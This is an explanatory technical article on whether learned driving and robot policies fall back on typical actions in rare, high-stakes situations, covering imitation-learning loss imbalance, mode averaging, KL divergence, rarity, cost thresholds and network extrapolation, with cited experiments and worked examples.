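# Do learned policies fall back on typical behavior in rare, high-stakes situations?

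## Learned policies, typical actions and rare situations

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat, for example, follows a simple policy of turning the heating on below 19 degrees. Hand-written rules work badly in a kitchen or on a city street, where the system observes a stream of camera images, so engineers instead train a neural network to choose the actions. The trained network is called a learned policy.

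Learned policies now drive cars, move robot arms and operate software. A recurring worry is that they do the usual thing even when it is dangerous. For example, a car might keep cruising toward a stopped truck because the drivers in its training data were almost always cruising. Whether policies fail this way is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because several different faults can cause the same crash.

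### Training and testing a policy

Training a policy requires some signal of how well it is doing. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two sources for this signal. Reinforcement learning uses a reward. A robot vacuum might gain a point for each patch of floor it cleans and lose ten for getting stuck under the sofa, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. Imitation learning uses demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert's actions and the situations in which the expert took them. The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavior cloning. For example, a person repeatedly steers a robot arm by joystick to load a dishwasher, while software stores each camera image with the matching joystick movement. Supervised learning then fits a network to predict the movement from the image.

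An end-to-end policy is a single trained system that turns raw input, such as camera images, into actions, such as steering, or a planned path. ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s, did this for road-following. The older alternative splits driving among separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their motion and planning. Modern end-to-end systems often keep such intermediate steps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts these systems as end-to-end as long as all their parts are trained for the final driving behavior.

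Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Their developers start with a model pretrained on images and text and train it further to output actions, so that a kitchen robot can respond to an instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf". The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces the term to RT-2, a robot policy that output its movements as text tokens.

Researchers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use a distribution shift, as when a policy trained on summer driving has to drive in snow. A cloned policy can also cause the shift through its own errors. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives the example of a robot that grasps a cup slightly out of alignment. The cup then sits crooked in the gripper, which no demonstration shows, so the next movement is more likely to go wrong too. Guan and colleagues describe errors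 compounding the same way in cars, which drift from the expert's path until they leave the route or collide. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem covariate shift and ranks it among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies in use.

Collecting more data helps less than one would hope, because there are many kinds of unusual situations. A delivery driver may see a mattress in the road once a year and a loose horse once in a career, but something unusual happens most weeks. The long tail refers to these kinds of situations, which are each rare but together make up a steady share of experience.

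Testers evaluate driving policies with open-loop or closed-loop tests. An open-loop test replays a recording and compares the policy's plan with what the expert did. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, and its actions affect what happens next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one driving benchmark, calls closed-loop testing more faithful because every scene a driver meets follows from earlier choices, including mistakes. For safety, testers mostly run closed-loop tests in simulators. The two methods can give conflicting results. Guan and colleagues explain that a policy may match the recording but be unable to recover from a small deviation, and that a plan that differs from the recording may be safer.

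### Rare, unfamiliar and high-stakes

Writing about safety tends to conflate rarity, unfamiliarity and stakes. Rarity is how seldom a situation occurs, in the world or in the training data. An input is unfamiliar to a particular model if it differs so much from the training inputs that training did not determine the right output. Stakes are how bad a wrong action would be.

A situation can be rare, unfamiliar to the model, or high-stakes without being either of the others. A hearse is rare, but it looks and moves like any long car, so a policy does no worse by treating it as one. If a warehouse robot's new camera tints everything blue, every image is unfamiliar to the model. The tint is permanent, so the situation isn't rare, and little is at stake if the robot stacks foam blocks. A pedestrian on a city crosswalk is common and familiar, but a mistake there can kill.

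Situations that are rare and high-stakes for a policy need not look strange. Driving records seldom show a moving car close behind a stationary obstacle in its own lane, because competent drivers seldom let this happen, yet the obstacle may be an ordinary parked car. A pretrained VLA may also have learned from web images what a horse looks like without ever receiving a demonstration of how to respond to one.

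### A hypothesis that can fail

An action is typical if it is the most common one in the training data, either overall or in situations that look similar. For a car, the typical action overall is to stay in lane at about the same speed. Beside traffic cones, it may be to change lanes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark of simulated road scenes, describes a planner that made a wide evasive maneuver around a mailbox on the center line, although the mailbox did not block its path. The mailbox stood roughly where cones stand in the simulator's roadworks. The maneuver was also a fallback to typical behavior, even though it was not the most common action overall.

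The hypothesis makes two predictions about rare states that require an atypical action. The policy's errors should resemble typical behavior rather than noise, and they should be more frequent than in ordinary states with the same place, speed and traffic but without the unusual feature. The hypothesis fails if either prediction is wrong.

The prediction about frequency is weak on its own, because nearly every theory of why networks fail predicts more errors in odd conditions. A sharper test is whether an oddity does more harm when it changes the right action. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for robot arms. They compared nuisance changes, such as a reworded instruction or a new object color, which can leave the familiar movement valid, with counterfactual changes, such as swapped object positions or a new target, which require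 a different movement. In each of four task suites, both vision-language-action models they tested did worse on every kind of counterfactual change than on any kind of nuisance change. Gerstenecker and colleagues found a similar split in driving. The performance of their four strongest models fell least when the right response to an odd sight was to drive on normally. It fell most, by an average of 53.6 percent on a score combining driving quality and success, when the right response was rare in the training data, such as stopping and waiting at a complete blockage.

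Testing the prediction about resemblance requires examining the wrong actions. Chen and colleagues labeled 381 runs of one robot policy on altered tasks. The policy followed a familiar behavior in 69 percent of runs, met the changed requirement fully or nearly in 27 percent, and failed without any coherent movement in 4 percent. Excluding runs where the familiar behavior could still have been correct, the familiar share rises to 87 percent of 291 runs. This is good evidence that failures can be orderly, but the runs used tabletop tasks close to the training ones, so they don't directly show how policies behave in dangerous situations.

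People sometimes use "mode-seeking" loosely to mean any pull toward the most common action, whatever the cause. Strictly, it describes a training objective that makes a model concentrate on one common option (a mode) and neglect the others. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) classes ordinary imitation as the opposite, mode-covering, because the fitted model spreads its probability over everything the demonstrators did. Strict mode-seeking can be useful. For example, a car that could pass an obstacle on the left or the right has to choose, and *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that committing to one option can prevent dangerous hesitation. The hypothesis about rare situations uses the loose sense, so the fact that ordinary imitation is mode-covering does not refute it.

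### Rival explanations

Suppose the car hits the stationary obstacle. One rival explanation is that networks behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and this car could as easily have swerved onto the sidewalk. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, described the driving policies of the time as prone to "fail in unpredictable ways" in novel scenes. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, wrote that networks were widely believed to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. They then presented evidence against this belief from image and text tasks, in which outputs drifted toward a constant as the inputs became less familiar.

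A policy may also act as usual because it never detected the hazard. In some of the crashes that Gerstenecker and colleagues examined, the policy TransFuser++ missed an obstacle that was plain in its laser scanner data. From the outside this looks just like fallback, since a policy that has detected nothing will drive as it does on an empty road. In another scene, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed. Better detection might fix the first failure but would not fix the second.

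A policy may also be unable to produce the right action. If no demonstrator ever stopped and waited at a blocked road, the part of the network that generates paths may not be able to generate a plan to do so, even if the rest of the network has detected the blockage.

The remaining rival explanation is that nothing went wrong. Most dark patches on a road are shadows or tar, and a car that braked for all of them would be dangerous. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that the patch is a solid object, *B* the loss from braking needlessly and *C* the loss from a collision. Carrying on has the lower expected loss when *pC* < (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *C*). If a collision is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, carrying on is defensible only when *p* is below about one in a thousand. The usual action is therefore often the right choice, and a tester who counts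 only collisions will mistake some reasonable decisions that turned out badly for defects. This explanation no longer applies once the obstacle is in plain view.

### Changing one fact at a time

A recording of the crash cannot settle which explanation is true. A counterfactual test can do better, because it pairs two scenes that differ in a single fact, chosen so that the tester knows whether the right action changes. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, built such pairs in a simulator for Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA that writes out its reasoning before it plans. Street, speed, recent motion and camera views were the same in both scenes. One had a stationary obstacle in the lane and the other did not, so the car should stop in the first and drive on in the second. The explanations predict different results:

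| Explanation | Plan when the obstacle is added | Result of a further check |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback to typical behavior | Stays too close to the empty-road plan | The network's internal signals reveal the obstacle, and a safe plan appears once testers impose the constraint |
| Erratic output | Changes in no consistent direction | Slightly different scenes produce scattered plans |
| Hazard never perceived | Stays the same | The internal signals do not reveal the obstacle |
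| Inability to produce the action | Remains unsafe | No safe plan appears even when testers impose the constraint |
| Reasonable bet | Changes little while the evidence is weak | The plan becomes safe as the evidence becomes clear |

With the obstacle present, 58.1 percent of the plans ran into the space it occupied. A simple decoder reading the network's visual signals could distinguish the obstacle scenes from the empty ones almost perfectly, which is evidence against a failure to perceive the obstacle. Cercola and colleagues then supplied the obstacle's exact position as a constraint while the unchanged network generated its path. The share of bad plans fell to 14.5 percent, which shows that the network was able to brake. All the remaining bad plans occurred at a range of 8 meters, where a car or truck left no room to stop. Unfamiliarity may have contributed to the failure, since simulated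 images differ from real ones, but the failure persisted in reconstructions of real drives.

These results favor fallback over the competing explanations, but the fallback was only partial. Most of the plans at 8 meters braked nearly to a stop, but too late. The obstacle had some influence on the plan, though far less than the car's own recent speed.

The argument from decoding also has a gap, because a decoder can find information that the policy never uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested whether a robot arm's policy used the information in its network by cutting connections inside it. When they moved the target object away from its place in the training scenes, the arm reached it in 29 of 200 trials. Cutting the route that links the object's name to its position in the image lowered the count to 0, so the policy had been using that information. Cutting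 the direct route from instruction to action instead raised the count to 64, so the arm's habit of reaching for the training location had been overriding the location the network had found. Tests on familiar scenes cannot detect such a habit, because there it leads to the same place as the image information. With the object in its training place, cutting the direct route made almost no difference (199 reaches in 200 trials).

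A driving policy can change its plan in response to a hazard without avoiding it. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into real driving scenes, therefore scores the size of the change separately from the clearance the new plan leaves. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead erased pedestrians from real camera frames. They examined 787 cases, across six policies, in which the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have come within a meter of that person. They counted a case as avoidance if the plan made with the pedestrian in view shifted by at least half a meter and left at least half a meter more clearance. Fifteen cases (1.9 percent) met both criteria.

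Most of the plans hardly moved, which fits fallback and unperceived hazards equally well. There is also some support for erratic output. In a related set of 121 cases where the plan did move, 43 shifts increased clearance and 42 reduced it, although much of the movement toward pedestrians came from one policy, SimLingo, which had trained in simulation and was running on real images. DiffusionDrive's plans seldom reached a pedestrian, but they also seldom reached the same spot when the pedestrian was erased. They covered only about half the distance a human driver covered, so the policy's safety came from short plans rather than from responding to pedestrians. Further training that lengthened its plans could remove that safety.

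## What imitation training rewards when some situations are rare

The training objective may be one reason learned policies fall back on typical behavior. Behavior cloning adjusts a network to lower its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the demonstrations. The loss is usually an average over recorded steps, so a step of emergency braking counts as much as a step of cruising, and a driving log contains far more cruising.

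### A loss weighted by frequency

Many policies output a probability for each possible action. The loss at one step is then −log *π*(*a*|*s*), where *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action *a* in situation *s*. It is zero when the policy was certain of that action and grows as the probability falls. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, group the steps by the behavior they show and rewrite the average as a sum over groups:

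*L* = *ρ*₁*L*₁ + *ρ*₂*L*₂ + … + *ρ*ₖ*L*ₖ

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the share of steps in group *i* and *L*ᵢ is the average loss within it.

Suppose that 0.03 percent of steps require braking, and that the policy gives braking a probability of only 0.01 at those steps. The loss at each of them is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. Averaged over the dataset, this is 0.0003 × 4.6 ≈ 0.0014 nats per step, so learning to brake perfectly would reduce the average loss by only that much. Raising the probability of cruising from 0.99 to 0.992 on the other steps would reduce it by more, 0.9997 × ln(0.992/0.99) ≈ 0.0020 nats.

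The policy may still learn to brake, because a network that can tell the two kinds of step apart, and that trains for long enough, reaches a lower loss by getting both right. The weights matter when improving predictions on one group makes them worse on another. In the extreme case, the network cannot distinguish braking steps from the rest at all. It must then give the same probabilities at every step, and the loss is lowest when the probability of braking equals its overall frequency, 0.0003.

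Real networks fall between these cases, since most of their parameters affect many situations. Training changes the parameters a little at a time along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. In a policy that chooses only between braking and cruising, one parameter might raise or lower the score for braking in every situation. With the probabilities above (0.01 for braking in both kinds of step), the cruising steps push this parameter down about 34 times as hard as the braking steps push it up. The resulting error favors the typical action, as the fallback hypothesis predicts.

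A low average loss is also weak evidence about rare behavior. Parekh and colleagues show that the loss on group *i* can be as high as *L*/*ρ*ᵢ. If training stops at an average loss of 0.001 nats per step, the common action must have a probability of about 0.999 on a typical step, but in the worst case the loss on braking steps could still be 3.3 nats, which corresponds to a braking probability of about 0.04.

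The same paper tests imbalance on a simulated robot arm. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations of picking up a block from each of three regions of a table. Cutting any one region to 9 demonstrations and raising the others to 27 significantly lowered success in the region that was cut. A second task, in which a light bulb indicated whether to open a drawer or move a slider, gave the same result. The cut reduced both the number of relevant demonstrations and their share of the dataset, so either could explain the drop. But weighting the behaviors equally, with no new demonstrations, improved success on both tasks, which suggests that the share itself matters. The region that was cut still had 14 percent of the demonstrations, so the experiment is weak evidence about hazards that appear in one step out of several thousand.

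In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) attribute two driving failures to this imbalance. The car brakes late or weakly, or it stops well at a red light and then fails to pull away on green. The usual open-loop score, the average distance between planned and recorded paths, captures neither failure. As the second failure shows, a rare action need not be a cautious one. In *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the least frequent action was the short burst of acceleration after a light turns green, and giving extra weight to infrequent actions improved simulated driving.

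### Averaging two good options into a bad one

Some policies output a single number, such as a steering angle, and training minimizes the squared difference from the demonstrator's number. The mean is the best single guess under squared error. Suppose drivers facing an obstacle swerve left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half. A policy that always swerves right has a squared error of 0 on half the examples and 4 on the rest, an average of 2. A policy that drives straight (0) into the obstacle has a squared error of 1 every time, half the loss of the safe swerve. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes an example with a racing driver, in which the cloned policy interpolates between the driver's left and right turns and hits the obstacle.

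This crash came from averaging rather than fallback, though the two are easy to confuse here because cars also usually go straight. Averaging requires demonstrators who chose different actions in situations the policy can't distinguish, and it can produce an action that none of them took, as at a fork in the road, where the average of left and right is straight ahead, into the divider.

Some evidence of averaging comes from real roads. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared steering models on three stretches of road with side roads, with three passes per stretch for each model. Counting a slight swerve as half, the model trained by ordinary regression swerved toward the side road in 89 percent of passes, compared with 33 percent for a model that could represent several separate options. Nine passes per model is a small sample, and the better models did not need fewer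 human interventions overall, since most of the route had only one sensible steering angle.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in robotics in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. On four simulated navigation tasks with several valid routes, a regression policy followed the average of those routes, which was invalid, and never succeeded. Regression also scored 0 percent on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, while another policy that had learned only one of the two grasps succeeded 85 percent of the time. But the standard simulated benchmarks contained hardly any such choices. The estimated number of distinct options per situation was close to 1 in most of them and at most about 1.2, and regression remained competitive. Averaging between equally good options is therefore unlikely to explain most failures on those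 benchmarks.

A policy trained with squared error can also average across situations that it fails to tell apart. If full braking is 1 and no braking is 0, and 3 in 10,000 indistinguishable steps call for full braking while the rest call for none, the error is lowest when the policy outputs the mean, 0.0003. The policy then falls back on typical behavior and barely brakes when it should brake fully, even though the demonstrators never disagreed.

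### Covering the modes, then choosing one

A policy that outputs probabilities doesn't have to average the demonstrators' actions. How training measures the difference between the policy and the demonstrators partly determines whether the policy keeps several options or concentrates on one. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be taken in either direction. Let *p*(*a*) be the demonstrators' probability of action *a* in some situation and *π*(*a*) the policy's.

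- Forward KL is the sum over actions of *p*(*a*) log[*p*(*a*)/*π*(*a*)].
- Reverse KL is the sum over actions of *π*(*a*) log[*π*(*a*)/*p*(*a*)].

Forward KL becomes very large if the demonstrators sometimes take an action to which the policy gives almost no probability. Reverse KL becomes very large if the policy often takes an action that the demonstrators almost never take. Suppose the demonstrators go left or right around an obstacle with probability 0.495 each and straight on with probability 0.01, and compare two imperfect policies:

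| | Left | Straight on | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out policy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Committed policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward KL of the committed policy is 0.495 ln(0.495/0.98) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.01) + 0.495 ln(0.495/0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 0 + 1.93 = 1.59, where the large term comes from the neglected right turn. The reverse KL of the spread-out policy is 2 × 0.30 ln(0.30/0.495) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.01) ≈ −0.30 + 1.48 = 1.18, where the large term comes from driving straight on. Forward KL ranks the spread-out policy as better, even though it hits the obstacle 40 percent of the time, while reverse KL ranks the committed policy as better.

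The same contrast holds for continuous actions. Suppose the demonstrators' actions form two narrow, equal peaks at −1 and +1, each with variance *σ*², and the policy is a single bell curve. Forward KL is lowest when the curve has the data's mean, 0, and variance, 1 + *σ*². A curve that matches one peak has a reverse KL of only about ln 2, or 0.69, however far away the other peak is, because the demonstrators' density at the matched peak is about half the policy's. This is the best reverse-KL fit only if the peaks are far enough apart. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows a reverse-KL fit that covers both peaks instead.

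Ordinary imitation makes the recorded actions as probable as possible (maximum likelihood), which minimizes forward KL. This is because the average of −log *π*(*a*) over the demonstrators' actions equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, which measures their variability and is unaffected by training. Maximum likelihood is therefore mode-covering. A sufficiently flexible policy could match the demonstrators exactly, as in the table's first row, and minimizing KL in either direction would then give the same policy.

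Forward KL is described as mode-covering, but it protects rare behavior less than that name suggests. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) derives the minimum forward KL for a policy that gives too little probability to some set of actions. If demonstrators brake 0.03 percent of the time in situations that look alike to the policy, and the policy brakes a tenth as often, that minimum is about 0.0004 nats. The penalty is infinite if the policy gives braking zero probability, but it can be tiny even when that probability is far too low.

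Practical policies may not cover the modes anyway. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that diffusion policies, which turn random noise into actions in many small steps, often concentrate on one mode per observation. It attributes this to how developers build datasets and notes that such models come close to memorizing their data at the usual dataset sizes. Relatedly, Datres and colleagues prove that a network that maps noise to actions smoothly cannot give much probability to many widely separated options. If it does reach them all, it may also produce invalid actions in between. On their two hardest tasks, with 16 routes each, policies that covered nearly all the routes still succeeded only 37 to 52 percent of the time.

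The way a policy selects actions can also make it fall back on typical behavior, even if it has learned the rare action. Under greedy decoding, a policy always takes its most probable action. If it gives braking a probability of 0.3 and cruising 0.7, the policy would brake 30 percent of the time with sampling but never with greedy decoding.

Reinforcement learning can do the selecting during training instead. A common method, also used in tuning language models to human preferences, maximizes expected reward minus a penalty, *β* times the reverse KL from a reference policy *π*ref, which is usually the imitation-trained one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this is the same as minimizing reverse KL to a target distribution proportional to *π*ref(*a*) exp(*R*(*a*)/*β*), where *R* is the reward. The ratio between two actions in the target is then

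*π*\*(*a*)/*π*\*(*b*) = [*π*ref(*a*)/*π*ref(*b*)] × exp[(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*))/*β*]

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two conclusions from this ratio. When *β* is small, small differences in reward become very large differences in probability. If two actions earn the same reward, their relative probability stays the same as in the reference policy. They argue that the shape of the target distribution matters more than the direction of the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the narrowing to maximizing expected reward, and says the penalty only counteracts it.

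Mode-seeking training does not necessarily favor the typical action, because the outcome depends on whether the reward reflects the hazard. Suppose the reference policy is 99 times as likely to cruise as to brake. If the reward does not account for near misses, so that both actions score equally, that ratio stays the same. If braking scores 9 points more and *β* is 1, the target policy is about 82 times as likely to brake as to cruise.

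### The curse of rarity

Rare events also make the gradient noisy. Training software estimates the gradient from a batch of examples at a time. If 0.03 percent of steps call for braking, only about 26 percent of batches of 1,000 steps contain even one of them. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, put the problem as a theorem about two ways of estimating the gradient from the same *n* samples. The first averages the contributions of all samples. The second sets the contributions of ordinary samples to zero and keeps only those of the rare, safety-critical ones. If the ordinary contributions cancel out on average, both estimates are correct on average, but their variances differ:

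Var(all samples) ≥ 10ʳ × Var(critical samples only), where *r* = −log₁₀ *P*(critical)

The factor 10ʳ is one divided by the probability of a critical event, so it is about 3,300 when the probability is 0.03 percent and a million when it is one in a million. Liu and Feng add that the problem gets worse as a car becomes safer, because it meets fewer critical events to learn from. To address this, their dense reinforcement learning method trains only on the critical states.

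The factor depends on a second assumption, that the size of a sample's gradient is unrelated to whether the sample is critical. Liu and Feng think this is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are close to random. It should fail later in behavior cloning, because a braking step that the policy gets badly wrong produces a much larger gradient than a cruising step it already gets right. The true penalty could then be far below 3,300. The first assumption also fits imitation less well than it fits Liu and Feng's own application, training simulated traffic to challenge a self-driving car, because in imitation the policy learns a great deal from cruising steps at first.

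The theorem also concerns noise rather than bias. It explains why a policy learns about rare events slowly and might handle them badly, but not why its errors would resemble cruising. To explain that, the argument must also assume that common and rare situations share parameters, or that the policy cannot tell the two apart.

### When the typical action is the right one

None of this shows that a policy should brake more often. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule behind the braking threshold for dark patches, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a needless stop, 1,000 for a collision and zero for a correct decision, stopping has the lower expected loss once the chance of a hazard exceeds about 1 in 1,000.

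Suppose that one dark patch in 5,000 is a solid object. A car that stops for every patch makes 4,999 needless stops, each with a penalty of 1, to avoid one collision with a penalty of 1,000. Driving on is the better policy, even though it eventually causes a crash. The threshold for stopping also rises with the penalty for a needless stop. On a busy highway, where a sudden stop might cause a rear-end collision, that penalty could average 50, which would raise the threshold to nearly 5 percent.

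Cars can also slow down. If slowing carries a penalty of 0.2 and reduces the expected collision penalty from 1,000 to 200, it is better than cruising or stopping when the chance of a hazard is between about 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 250. A policy that only cruises or stops never takes the best action in that range.

When the chance of a hazard is 1 percent, driving on has an expected loss of 10 and stopping has an expected loss of 0.99. But a system that acts on whichever possibility is more likely will drive on until the chance reaches 50 percent, as if a collision and a needless stop were equally bad.

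### Costs that reach the policy only through demonstrations

Behavior cloning trains a policy on situations and actions, without information about how bad the consequences could be. The policy can still learn caution, because good drivers have already weighed those consequences. If they brake whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds 1 in 1,000, and the policy can recognize the same situations, copying them reproduces that threshold even though it isn't given explicitly in the training data.

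Imitating a good demonstrator can lead to bad decisions when the demonstrator knows more than the policy. Suppose a driver can see which dark patches are tar and which are objects, but the patches look identical in the policy's camera images. One patch in 100 is an object, and the driver correctly brakes only for that one. The policy that best imitates this driver gives braking a probability of 0.01 at every patch, so under greedy decoding it never brakes. If each unnecessary stop has a penalty of 1 and hitting an object has a penalty of 1,000, braking at all 100 patches gives a total penalty of 99, compared with 1,000 for never braking. The policy should therefore brake at every patch, because it can't tell which one is the object.

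Demonstrations also carry little information about how bad a collision is. A driver who treats a collision as 10 times as bad as a needless stop and one who treats it as 1,000 times as bad will both brake for an obvious truck. Their choices differ only when the chance of a hazard is between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 11. Such moments are uncommon, and a dataset of competent driving contains few of the crashes that would also reveal the difference.

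The loss also does not distinguish harmless errors from disastrous ones. If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats whether the alternative was a slightly late lane change or a collision. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) calls a state critical if success depends strongly on the action chosen there, and proposes measuring this to decide where to collect data or intervene. This measure would distinguish braking hard for a child from the equally rare burst of acceleration at a green light, which weighting by frequency cannot do.

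*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a car near a cliff. A learner scored only on how often it disagrees with the expert might do well by driving straight off the edge, because the expert's only choice after that is to go straight, which is easy to predict. The paper's alternative, AggreVaTe, lets the policy drive until a random moment, tries some action, hands control back to the expert and records the total penalty that follows. Training then favors actions with low recorded penalties over actions that merely match the expert's.

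The method requires a safe place to try bad actions, and it scores each action by how well an expert does after taking over. Ross and Bagnell describe how these scores can mislead. If the expert can safely follow a narrow road between two cliffs but the policy cannot, the scores will still favor the narrow road.

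## What neural networks output on unfamiliar inputs

Training constrains a policy's actions in situations like those in its dataset. In other situations, the action depends on how the network extrapolates. Kang and colleagues found that a network's outputs drift toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is usually close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution.

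### The best prediction without looking

If *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are the training labels and *L* is the loss, the optimal constant solution is the single output *f* that minimizes

[*L*(*f*, *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*, *y*ₙ)] / *n*

The constant prediction that minimizes training loss is the average label under squared error, and the share of each label in the training data under the log loss of ordinary imitation. A driving policy that reverts to this prediction responds the same way whether or not it should brake. Under greedy decoding it picks the most common action, so it will keep cruising in any situation it does not recognize.

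Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, including product reviews and photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions. They made the inputs less familiar by, for example, adding noise, replacing photographs with sketches, or using skin images from patients in other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. Its score was 0.5 if it could only guess and 1 if it was always right. As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution. The trend held for three loss functions and for convolutional networks and transformers.

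Shrinking outputs could explain part of this. If a classifier's raw outputs shrink, its probabilities become nearly equal, which is also the optimal constant solution when the classes are balanced. But one of the three losses trained networks to predict a number and a margin of uncertainty. The optimal constant solution for that loss has a wide margin, and the predicted margin grew on unfamiliar inputs, which shrinking outputs would not explain.

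The evidence on transformers is more limited. It comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified, to make the shift larger. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this filter could itself have moved the average output toward the constant.

### How the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signal by a matrix of weights and adds numbers called biases, which are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues found that trained weights respond mainly to the few directions in which training inputs lie. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of it, and the losses compound. If each of ten layers passed on 80 percent as much of an unfamiliar signal as of a familiar one, only 11 percent as much would be left at the end, and the biases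 would largely determine the output.

They checked this on rotated handwritten digits and noisy photographs. The more they rotated or degraded the images, the weaker the signal became in the later layers. They calculated that with no signal at all, the last layers would output something close to the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, showed the same pattern when tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

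It is less clear why the biases should encode the best constant. For a simplified two-class network, Kang and colleagues prove that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore reflects the full dataset only if those examples have the same mix of labels. In driving, braking is probably overrepresented among them, which would make the default somewhat more cautious than the average action in the data. Kang and colleagues left imitation learning to future work.

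*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a similar result, with a different argument, for transformers that make predictions from tables of data. When queries are so far from the data in the table that the network attends about equally to every row, it makes the same prediction for all of them. The proof assumes equal attention, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### When outputs do not settle

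Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Images deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger internal signals than ordinary digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward the constant when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher and higher ages when they were speckled with noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore still contain something that strongly triggers a learned response, as may have happened with the planner that swerved around a mailbox as if it were a traffic cone.

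A more general objection is that some networks' outputs never level off. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute *x*² for values between −3 and 3. A network built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, continues in a straight line beyond its training data. If it has learned the slope at the edge correctly, it follows 6*x* − 9, which gives 27 at *x* = 6 instead of the correct 36. The error grows without limit farther out.

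What a network outputs far from its training data depends partly on its architecture. Layer normalization rescales the signal inside a network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, for some training sets, extremely wide networks without it can produce arbitrarily large outputs far from the data. Including a single normalization layer anywhere in such a network keeps the average output (over random starting weights) within a bound. In the paper's small experiments, networks without normalization continued the local trend, while the outputs of normalized networks leveled off.

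However, a network's output can level off without reverting to the optimal constant solution. One of Rocha and colleagues' networks, built from units whose output saturates, leveled off near 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other. Under squared error, the optimal constant is the average of *x*² over that range, which is 3.

Rocha and colleagues conclude that each account is right for some networks. Outputs diverge in regression networks with no normalization and no limit on their output. They tend to converge when inputs are high-dimensional, like images, and normalization or a probability output keeps values in range. Most recent policies that work from camera images fit the second description better. Rocha and colleagues consider convergence the more dangerous failure in some respects, because a plausible value attracts less suspicion. That seems right for a car, because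 an engineer can reject steering commands beyond some limit, but a command to hold speed and stay in lane passes any such check even when it is wrong.

### Choosing the default

If a network reverts to the optimal constant solution, its designers can try to choose a loss for which that solution is cautious. Kang and colleagues did this for image classification with an option to abstain. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. They trained a network to predict the reward for each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores an average of (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5, so a network that reverts to predicting each option's average reward will abstain.

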